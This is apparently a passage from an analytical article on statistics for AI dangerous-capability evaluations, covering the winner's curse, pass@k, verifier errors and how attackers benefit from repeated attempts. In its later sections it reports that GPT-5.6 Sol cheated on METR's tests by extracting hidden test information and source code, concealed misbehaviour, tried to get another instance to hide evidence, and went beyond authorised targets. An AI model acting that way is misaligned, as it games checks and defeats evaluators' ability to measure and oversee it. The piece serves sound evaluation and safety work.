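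Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that starts from a slightly wider interval of this kind and applies the conditional calculation within it. They compared the methods on neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones, measuring children's later income in percentile points. Ordinary intervals, which ignore selection, had an average width of 1.13 points, compared with 3.58 for the hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional method. The hybrid is their default unless someone needs a guarantee about one particular winner. An evaluator who plans to publish a specific scaffold might need that guarantee, but a regulator who reads the results of many searches can usually accept one that holds across them.

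All these intervals assume that errors are approximately normal and that their size is known. These assumptions are weak when a configuration has succeeded at only two or three tasks.

### The order of the three rates

Apart from SIREN's blend, these methods all estimate the true rate of the configuration that scored highest, but another configuration may have a higher true rate. A short proof establishes the order of the relevant quantities, and it requires only that each configuration's score be right on average.

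Let p* be the true rate of the best configuration in the search. In every search, the highest observed score is at least as high as the best configuration's own observed score, because that score is one of those in the comparison. The best configuration's score averages p* over many searches, so the highest observed score must average at least p*. Also, in every search, the winner's true rate is at most p*, because no configuration has a higher true rate than the best one. Its average is therefore at most p* too. So:

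expected highest observed score ≥ true rate of the best configuration ≥ expected true rate of the winner

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves both parts and shows when the quantities are equal. The highest observed score is right on average only if the best configuration always comes top. The winner's true rate equals p* on average only if the search never picks an inferior configuration. When all the configurations are equally good, the search can't pick an inferior one, so a held-out score is an unbiased estimate of p*.

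In the variant, the highest of the 50 true rates should be about 2.25 × 3 points above the mean, or 16.7%. The three figures are then:

| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Highest observed score | 19.5% |
| True rate of the best configuration | 16.7% |
| True rate of the winner | 14.8% |

The developer's threshold of 15% falls between the last two. A perfect correction of the winner's score would, on average, put the model just below the threshold. Yet there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 configurations has a true rate above 15%. The evaluator has therefore probably already run a configuration that crosses the threshold, but the chance that the winner is such a configuration is slightly below 50%.

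Van Hasselt, citing earlier proofs, explains that no method of estimating p* is unbiased for every possible set of true rates. The held-out score can be further from p* than the highest observed score. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 30 web advertisements had click rates between 2% and 5%, with 10,000 visitors each. A common form of repeated splitting underestimated the best advertisement's rate by more than the highest observed rate overestimated it. In another simulation, with 1,000 equally good advertisements and only 100 visitors each, the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high, while the split estimates were unbiased. Van Hasselt suggests calculating both, since close agreement makes it more likely that they are accurate, but warns against averaging them.

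### What an attacker would get from the same search

Suppose an attacker runs a search like the evaluator's, with 50 configurations of similar quality and 100 practice tasks, and then uses the winner on other tasks of the same kind. The attacker may choose a different configuration from the evaluator's, but on average the chosen configuration will succeed at 14.8% of those tasks. This is lower than its score of about 19.5% on the practice tasks, because the winner's curse affects the attacker too.

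An attacker who searches further can do better. The table shows what happens in the variant when the attacker tries the same number of configurations but tests each on more or fewer practice tasks.

| Practice tasks | Winner's expected score in practice | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.1% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 19.5% | 14.8% |
| 400 | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.1% | 16.4% |
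| No limit | 16.7% | 16.7% |

As the attacker practices on more tasks, the winner's observed score falls and its expected true rate rises, and both approach 16.7%, the true rate of the best configuration. The expected true rate passes the developer's 15% threshold at about 122 practice tasks, 22 more than the evaluator had. Trying more configurations also raises it. With 100 configurations and 100 practice tasks, it would be about 15.3%.

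Nobody in this example can expect any of these 50 configurations to keep succeeding at 19.5% of tasks. Repeated attempts at a single target can have a higher chance than that of at least one success, but they don't change how often one attempt works.

### Where the comparison can fail

The held-out rate describes performance on tasks like those in the test, and an attacker's targets may be different. The job-training trial that Andrews and colleagues studied shows how much this can matter. At the San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group during the third and fourth years. The site's lead was so large that correcting for selection changed the estimate by no more than $3. But when the US Department of Labor tried the same approach at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse could not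 explain the difference, and that features of the original site, such as its close ties with local employers, may have been hard to reproduce. A scaffold that scores best on practice networks could also do much worse against a network with active defenders, or better if real targets are easier than the test.

The attacker also needs practice tasks and a way to score them. This is fairly easy for hacking, because a capture-the-flag challenge shows whether an attempt has succeeded. It is much harder for laboratory work, where checking a protocol may require an expert or an experiment. An attacker who could not score any attempts would have to guess at a configuration and would succeed at about 10% of tasks in the variant. With unreliable scoring, the success rate would fall between that figure and the rate with reliable scoring, much as it does with a small practice set.

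If the evaluator publishes the winning configuration, however, an attacker can copy it, get its true rate without searching, and spend the whole search budget improving it. If the evaluator publishes the ten leading configurations, the attacker can concentrate the practice tasks on those ten. In either case, the attacker starts at the held-out rate, and a determined attacker should end up above it.

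### Does correcting the score hide danger?

The corrections keep the real benefit of searching, which matters to an evaluator who might worry that lowering a dangerous model's score makes it look safe. In the variant, a configuration picked at random would succeed at 10% of tasks and the winner at 14.8%, and the held-out score reflects that improvement. The extra improvement that score leaves out can be entirely illusory. When Hu and Tang started some of their loops from an instruction that already worked well and used 16 items for selection, the reported improvements averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On separate items, performance fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

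The worry is still partly justified, because the held-out rate in the variant is about 2 points below what the best configuration could do, and configurations the evaluator never tried might do even better.

Keeping the inflated score as a safety margin would work poorly, because the size of the margin has little to do with the danger. The margin is about 7 points when all 50 configurations truly succeed at 10% of tasks, so the search has no better configuration to find. It is less than a point when one configuration truly succeeds at 17% and the rest at 5%, even though the best configuration is then more capable.

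A better remedy is to test the leading configurations on additional practice tasks, pick the winner from the combined results, and then score it on tasks that played no part in the choice. The extra testing brings the winner's true rate closer to that of the best configuration, and the held-out tasks still keep the luck of selection out of the reported score. A held-out score well above 15% is good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. A score of 14.8% is much weaker evidence that it has not, because an attacker with a few more practice tasks could expect to do better.

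## When would an attacker also get the best of many attempts?

The held-out rate is an average over many tasks, but an attacker with one particular target needs only one success and may lose only time and money on the failures before it. This attacker can actually get the best result of many attempts.

The winner's curse affects scores because they are estimates, but a successful attempt is an outcome, with no estimation error to correct. If the 37th attempt copies a company's files, the attacker has them, even if the attempt was lucky and the same configuration would fail tomorrow.

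Suppose that, in the running example, 60 of the 100 tasks had at least one success among their 50 attempts. Then, if the judge marked the attempts correctly, 60% is an unbiased estimate of how often an attacker who made 50 attempts of the same kind at a similar task would succeed at least once. The estimate needs no correction for the winner's curse, because the attacker also gets the best of 50 attempts. It has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, since another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder.

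The winner's curse returns if the evaluator then reports only the best of several results. For example, an evaluator who gives each of 50 configurations ten attempts per task and reports the configuration that solved the most tasks has again picked the highest of 50 estimates.

### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, however. They could make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that this can give very noisy results. They made more attempts than k and used all of them. For a task with c successes in n attempts, their estimate is:

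pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups with at least one success. Chen and colleagues averaged it over 164 programming problems, with 200 attempts at each and k up to 100.

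In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a new version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten attempts, and 35 of them include only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

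Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which would put pass@3 anywhere from 19% to 96%. For k = 8 the formula gives 100%, because only seven of the ten attempts failed and any eight of them must include a success, but eight new attempts could still all fail. The formula can't be used for k above 10.

Putting the observed rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. With the observed rate of 30%, this shortcut gives 66% for three attempts. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Suppose that p is really 50% and the evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. They will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two a quarter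 of the time. In these cases the shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100%, for an average of 62.5%. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for an average of 75%.

Chen and colleagues proved that their estimate is unbiased and found that the shortcut's estimate was still too low when n was more than five times k. In a misuse test, that error makes the model look safer than it is.

### Why the average rate is not enough

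If every attempt has a 10% chance of success at every task, 50 attempts at a task almost always include a success, as the running example showed. But a configuration that always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average rate, and it still solves only 10% of them with 50 attempts at each. The table adds two invented cases between these extremes.

| Success rates on the tasks | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
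|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 19% on half, 1% on the other half | 10% | 49% | 70% |
| 20% on half, 0% on the other half | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For the same average success rate per attempt, the best-of-k figure is always lower when the model's chance of success varies across tasks than when it is the same for every task. Extra attempts add little on tasks the model already solves reliably, and they can't help on tasks where its chance is zero.

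Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined published results for a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates for the individual problems imply that ten attempts would solve only 61%, mainly because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

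The evaluator therefore has to estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results, as Chen and colleagues did. Even then, the evaluator can't tell from a handful of attempts whether the model never solves a task or solves it rarely. If the model fails all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were only 5%, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

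### Can the attacker recognise a success?

Pass@k applies to an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success, try again after a failure, vary their attempts, and pay for them.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k attempts picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. One version of their model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the problems' own tests were used to pick out a correct one. Without the tests, the best simple rule for that version was to keep the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, which solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from the extra attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

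In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has gained access or extracted hidden information. They also write that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers. This is true of capture-the-flag challenges, where the hidden string is either correct or not, but too strong for intrusion in general, since someone who has copied a set of files may not know whether they are complete or genuine.

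Laboratory protocols are much harder to check. If a novice can't tell which of 50 versions would work, a pass@50 score would reflect an expert's ability to choose as much as the model's ability to help the novice.

### Can the attacker try again?

Wei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of target. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. Their examples include a login page that locks an account after repeated failures. A resettable target, which they call "non-stateful", can be returned to its starting condition or copied, like a program that the attacker analyses on their own computer. They use pass@k for resettable targets and set k to 1 for stateful ones, reasoning that the attacker gets only one chance against those.

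The model's seven failed attempts at Cooling Tower had no consequences because nobody was defending the simulated network. The AI Security Institute describes its simulated networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access already gained. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, a news report on an earlier test, also notes that the institute's simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring. On a monitored network, the first failure might have alerted someone who then closed the way in. The model's pass@3 of 71% applies to an attacker who can fail unnoticed. An attacker with one try could expect something closer to the 30% rate, and even that assumes that defenders don't interrupt the attempt.

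Many real targets lie between one try and unlimited tries. A simple model captures this. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, and let each failure have a probability d of ending the attack, because the target locks the attacker out or a defender notices. The attack then ends either in a success, with probability p per attempt, or in a lockout, with probability (1 − p)d. An attacker who keeps going until one of these happens will succeed with probability:

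p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Eventual success if p is 10% | Eventual success if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 20% | 36% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

When success is rare, even a small chance of detection on each attempt removes most of the benefit of retrying, because the attacker has to go undetected through many failures. The model holds this chance, d, constant, whereas a real defender may grow more alert with each failure.

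An attacker can sometimes get around the limit of one try by building a copy of the target and practising on it, as Wei and colleagues note. The attacker searches on the copy, then uses only the best configuration on the real target. That configuration's held-out rate is then the relevant figure, subject to how closely the copy resembles the target.

Some attackers also don't care whom they hit. A criminal who wants to extort any company can make one attempt at each of 50 companies. If the model succeeds against 10% of such targets on average and the companies are chosen independently, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.5%. This holds even for the configuration that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Most companies would be safe from it, but the criminal only has to come across one of the vulnerable tenth. Shared defences could lower the criminal's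 chance of success, for instance if the first few companies warned the others.

### Do the attempts differ?

An attacker gains nothing from making an identical attempt fifty times. Wei and colleagues saw a similar problem within single runs, where their hacking agent often repeated the same command without making progress. Allowing a stuck run more steps did little to help, although a fresh run might have taken another path.

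An attacker can make attempts more varied by raising the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes a typical attempt worse but increases the chance that one of many will be right. An evaluator who selects the configuration with the best average score may therefore miss one that works better for an attacker who makes many attempts.

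Training can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues trained an open model on 33 of its own successful runs at practice hacking tasks. After five passes through these examples, it did better than the original model on test tasks it hadn't trained on, at every number of attempts they tested. After ten passes, it succeeded more often on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its solutions had become less varied, and its pass@k for larger k was lower on both the practice and the test tasks.

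The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. A human attacker's attempts are unlikely to be, because the attacker can use each failure to work out what to change. Wei and colleagues imitated this by letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failed run. The results of successive runs then depend on one another, so neither 1 − (1 − p)^k nor the estimate from Chen and colleagues applies. Wei and colleagues instead counted how many tasks the model had solved by the k-th run, and found that it solved more than in the same number of independent attempts. Pass@k from independent runs may therefore be too low when an attacker can learn from failures.

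### Can the attacker pay?

An attacker who can recognise a success stops at the first one, so on average they make fewer attempts than their limit allows. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the limit is 50, they will make about ten attempts on average. Against a target that the model can never break, they will make all 50.

In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, less than $36 of computing improved the success rate on 36 hacking tasks from a high school competition by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. A single run on those tasks is cheap. One attempt on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks takes tens of millions of tokens, so an attacker there may run out of money long before they would otherwise give up.

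Computing may also be the smaller part of what each attempt requires. In laboratory work, each additional attempt could need materials and weeks of somebody's time. The attacker needs repeated attempts at carrying out a protocol, and fifty of those take much more time and materials than fifty attempts at writing one.

### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Most verifiers fall between the two cases covered so far, in which the attacker either could or couldn't recognise a success. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which people rarely have in practice.

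In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested what happens without a reliable way to check each attempt. A model wrote programs until one passed a small set of tests, and a much larger hidden set then showed whether that program was correct. Some wrong programs passed the small set. Further attempts can't remove these false positives, because the small set doesn't distinguish them from correct programs. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match the accuracy that GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached with a single attempt.

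The ceiling has the same form as the lockout formula. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones, and the attacker acts on the first attempt it accepts. A false positive then ends the search just as a lockout would, so the table above, with f in place of d, gives the chance that the accepted attempt works. If 10% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong ones, an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds 69% of the time.

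Iyengar derived a general version that also covers verifiers that reject some correct attempts. It shows that the ceiling has little effect on short searches, because the loss compared with a perfect verifier that accepts the same share of correct attempts is at most the number of attempts times f. If 10% of attempts are correct and f is 1%, a search of five attempts succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 41% for a perfect verifier. A search of 50 attempts succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 99.5%. A verifier that seems adequate in a short test can therefore be inadequate for an attacker who relies on a long search, especially at tasks where correct attempts are rare.

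Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a false positive does harm. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested this way. The models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so longer searches are mostly spent on hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

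Whether this limit applies to an attacker depends on how much a false positive harms them. Stroebl and colleagues had software developers in mind, for whom a hidden bug can be worse than no program. An intruder whose method passes the verifier but fails on a resettable target has lost a few minutes and can resume the search, now knowing that the verifier was wrong. The limit applies when the attacker has to commit to one answer, for example because they have one chance at a monitored network or materials for one experiment.

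Stroebl and colleagues argue that correct attempts the verifier rejects matter less, because the model can produce more, but this requires further attempts. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired software, with a language model checking its repairs. With one attempt per problem, discarding the repairs that the checker rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some were correct and nothing replaced them. An attacker with one try may do better to use the attempt even if the verifier rejects it.

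An attacker who lacks a reliable test might ask several language models to check each answer. Iyengar measured the benefit using eight models as judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one raised the success rate on graduate-level science questions by 1.2 points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. It made almost no difference on mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers to those problems had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

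A verifier's error rate also depends on the model it checks. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the small set of tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among weaker models, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Both results can hold. Suppose that a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Only about 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are more likely to pass, but it makes fewer of them. On tasks that the strong model rarely solves, which are common in dangerous-capability tests, wrong answers that pass may outnumber correct ones.

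### Several configurations against one target

An attacker needn't repeat a single configuration. If they try several on the same target, with success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

An attacker who tries three configurations once each, with success chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%, chance of succeeding at least once. Using the best configuration three times would raise that to 49%, but the attacker usually doesn't know which one is best for this target. If one of three configurations succeeds 60% of the time against the target and the other two never do, trying each once gives a 60% chance of success, while picking one at random and using it three times gives only 31%.

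The probabilities in the product have to be those for the specific target. Evaluators more often have averages over many tasks, and multiplying these overstates the chance that at least one configuration succeeds if the configurations tend to solve the same tasks. For two configurations with average success rates a and b, the average chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) minus the covariance of their rates across tasks. If both always solve the same 10% of tasks and no others, the averages alone give 19%. Subtracting the covariance of 9 percentage points leaves 10%, so the second configuration adds nothing.

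Even different models share many of their failures. On the 128 mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different developers. If their failures had been unrelated, dividing the attempts between the two models would have raised the share of solved problems by about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Two prompts for the same model probably share at least as many failures, though Iyengar didn't test that.

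The most reliable way to measure what several configurations achieve together is to run them all on the same tasks and count the tasks that at least one of them solved. Anthropic reported such a count for Claude Mythos Preview, which fully exploited 21 of 41 known software flaws under at least one of two prompts. An attacker who tried both prompts could expect to exploit about the same share of similar flaws, if they could tell when an attempt had worked and could still try the second prompt after the first failed. The pooled count can't be lower than the count for the better prompt alone, so anyone comparing it with another model's result needs to check that both models had the same number of tries.

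## When is a single success real?

Counting every task solved at least once gives a task with one success the same weight as a task with a hundred. In a long search, some of the hardest tasks may have only one success among hundreds or thousands of failures. That success may be real, the judge may have made a mistake, or the model may have used a trick that works only inside the test. Even a real success is weak evidence of how soon an attacker could expect another.

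### What one success in 1,000 attempts shows

If an evaluator makes 1,000 independent attempts at one task and exactly one succeeds, the observed success rate is 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. These limits are the rates at which the chance of seeing at least one success, for the lower limit, or at most one, for the upper, is only 2.5%. An attacker whose attempts succeed at rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the average could be anywhere from about 180 to about 40,000 attempts.

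| Successes in 1,000 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Average attempts needed for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 180 to 40,000 |
| 2 | 0.024% to 0.72% | 140 to 4,100 |
| 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% | 86 to 620 |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.8% | 55 to 210 |

A second success helps a great deal, because it raises the lower end of the interval almost tenfold.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a result at the other extreme. The model broke into a simulated company network, built by the AI Security Institute, in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168 per attempt. This puts the true success rate above about 74%, so an attacker facing a similar network would need fewer than two attempts on average to succeed. If a model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts at the same price, the average cost of a success could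 be from about $30,000 to $6.7 million.

An evaluator who stops at the first success will also tend to overstate the success rate. If the true rate is 0.1% and the evaluator reports one divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate will average about 0.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very high figure. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this.

Choosing which task to report can be just as misleading. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a true success rate of one in 100,000, and the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts at each. The chance of at least one success is 63%. Any task with a success will have an observed rate at least 100 times its true rate, and even its 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above the true rate. This is the same winner's curse, but across tasks instead of configurations. The evaluator should at least report that the success came from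 100,000 attempts in total.

### How the judge's mistakes accumulate

These intervals assume the judge is always right. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 0.1% of failed attempts, and the task is impossible for the model. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

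| Failed attempts that the judge accepts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.26% | 2.6% | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |

A longer search makes an evaluator more likely to find a true success and more likely to report a false one, but an attacker can use only a true success.

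The effect of false successes depends on which score the evaluator reports. In the running example, with 50 configurations and 100 tasks, a 0.1% rate of false successes would add at most 0.1 percentage points to a typical configuration's average. But if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of its 50 attempts succeeds, the score would be about 5% even if every task were impossible.

When success is rare, false successes can outnumber real ones, as with an attacker's verifier. If a model solves a task in 0.01% of attempts, and the judge accepts every correct attempt and 0.1% of failed ones, only about 9% of the accepted attempts are real successes.

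McFadyen and colleagues checked one of their own judges, a small language model that marked answers to expert-level academic questions. They had two stronger models mark a sample of the answers again, and the two agreed on 2,370 of 2,373. The original judge had accepted 1 of the 2,186 answers that both stronger models marked wrong, a rate of 0.05% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.26%). McFadyen and colleagues calculated that, with ten attempts per question, such a judge would produce a false success on at most 0.5% of questions. By comparison, dividing a fixed token budget among ten attempts had raised the score by 18.9 points.

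The check is convincing for ten attempts but would not be for 1,000. The error rate is estimated from one mistake, so it is as uncertain as a success rate estimated from one success. Across the interval for that error rate, the chance of a false success in 1,000 attempts ranges from 9.5% to 93%.

McFadyen and colleagues add that the judge's errors were concentrated in 3 of the 20 sampled questions. This is little evidence that false successes are limited to a few questions, because in 22 of the 23 errors the judge rejected a correct answer.

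The same judge made much larger errors on medical questions, which it scored from 0 to 1. Its score was more than 0.2 too high on 17.0% of the answers checked and more than 0.2 too low on 18.1%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such balanced errors cancel out in an average. They don't cancel when an evaluator keeps the best of several attempts, because this favours answers the judge has overrated. Dividing the budget among ten attempts raised the success rate on these questions from 50% to 78%, and some of that gain may have come from the judge's errors.

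### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the judge marks an output correctly, but the model broke the rules to produce it. METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks where the model should succeed half the time. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a human expert.

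METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

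| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous scoring, its time horizon was more than 20 times as long. Ordinary statistical error is much smaller. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) said that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though wider for the newest models.

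METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR also considers its tasks too short to give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

Each treatment relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them if it had followed the rules, which is probably too pessimistic. Discarding them assumes that the other attempts are a fair guide to how the model would have done, but it may cheat most often when a task is too hard for it. Counting them as successes assumes that finding the answer is equivalent to doing the work. The model's ability without cheating probably lies between the estimates from counting them all as failures and all as successes, but that range is too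 wide to be of much use.

METR therefore based its conclusion instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR said that this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

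Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take humans far longer. Longer tasks can extend the range METR measures, but they do not determine how to score an attempt in which the model cheats.

### When breaking the rules is a relevant capability

An attacker has no reason to follow a test's rules, so a forbidden shortcut can still be evidence of danger. The evaluator needs to ask whether the shortcut would also work outside the test. Suppose a model enters a simulated network through a flaw the evaluator overlooked in widely used software. Real networks may have the same flaw, so an attacker could exploit it there. If the model instead finds the hidden string it was supposed to retrieve in a log file the evaluator forgot to delete, its success is very weak evidence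 that it could break into a real company's network.

Many shortcuts fall between these cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, it showed some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, but not that it could have written the program. An evaluator could count the attempt as a failure in the software test and investigate the model's hacking skill in a separate test. Similarly, a model that stole the answer key to a biology test would not have shown that it knew any biology.

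Test design can remove some of these doubtful cases. Engadget reports that the network GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had no deliberately planted attack path, unlike the AI Security Institute's earlier networks. The model therefore had no intended route to depart from, though a model could still cheat in such a test by attacking the software that runs the simulation.

How often a model cheats is a poor guide to what it could do for an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model behaved better, but an attacker would tell it to attack the unauthorised target. METR also believes that a test's prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat. An evaluator who wants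 to know whether a model can exploit a weakness should instruct it to try.

### Checking the success

The most informative check is to read the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did during the attempt. It can show that the model copied a correct answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating.

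A transcript can also show why a success was rare. If the model guessed a four-digit code, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a correct guess, which is much more precise than a confidence interval estimated from one success. If the success depended on an idea the model rarely produces, an attacker who already has that idea could put it in the prompt and succeed far more often.

Reviewers can miss a shortcut that looks like ordinary work, and a model may hide what it did. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI reported one kind of incident to METR in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore rates incidents, including cheating in METR's own tests, partly by the steps the model took to avoid detection.

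A second judge can catch mistakes in marking. If one judge accepts 0.1% of failed attempts, a second accepts 1%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.001%. The chance of at least one false success in 1,000 failed attempts then falls from 63% to about 1%. But judges often make the same errors, as Iyengar's eight judges did on mathematics problems. A second judge who sees only the final answer will also accept a correct answer that the model got by cheating.

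Extra judges can also discard real successes. The judge that McFadyen and colleagues checked rejected 12% of correct answers. If the evaluator sends a second judge only the attempts that the first accepted, the second judge cannot recover the real successes that the first rejected.

For some tasks, the evaluator can test what the model produced. If the model wrote a program that breaks into a server, the evaluator can run that program against ten fresh copies of the server. If it works every time, the success is real, even if the model rarely writes such a program. This check will not reveal whether the program depends on a flaw found only in the test environment.

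Rerunning the same configuration gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, for the same reason that a held-out score does. But estimating a low success rate takes many attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, 100 new attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing another success. Repetition also can't expose a systematic error, because a model that has found a loophole once may find it every time.

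In their analysis of which tasks a model can reach, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, usually out of five, to exclude lucky one-off successes. If a judge accepts 0.1% of failures, requiring two successes in five attempts instead of one cuts the chance of wrongly counting an impossible task from 0.5% to about 0.001%.

The cost is that the rule excludes many tasks an attacker could solve by trying repeatedly.

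| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least two successes in 5 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | over 99.9% |

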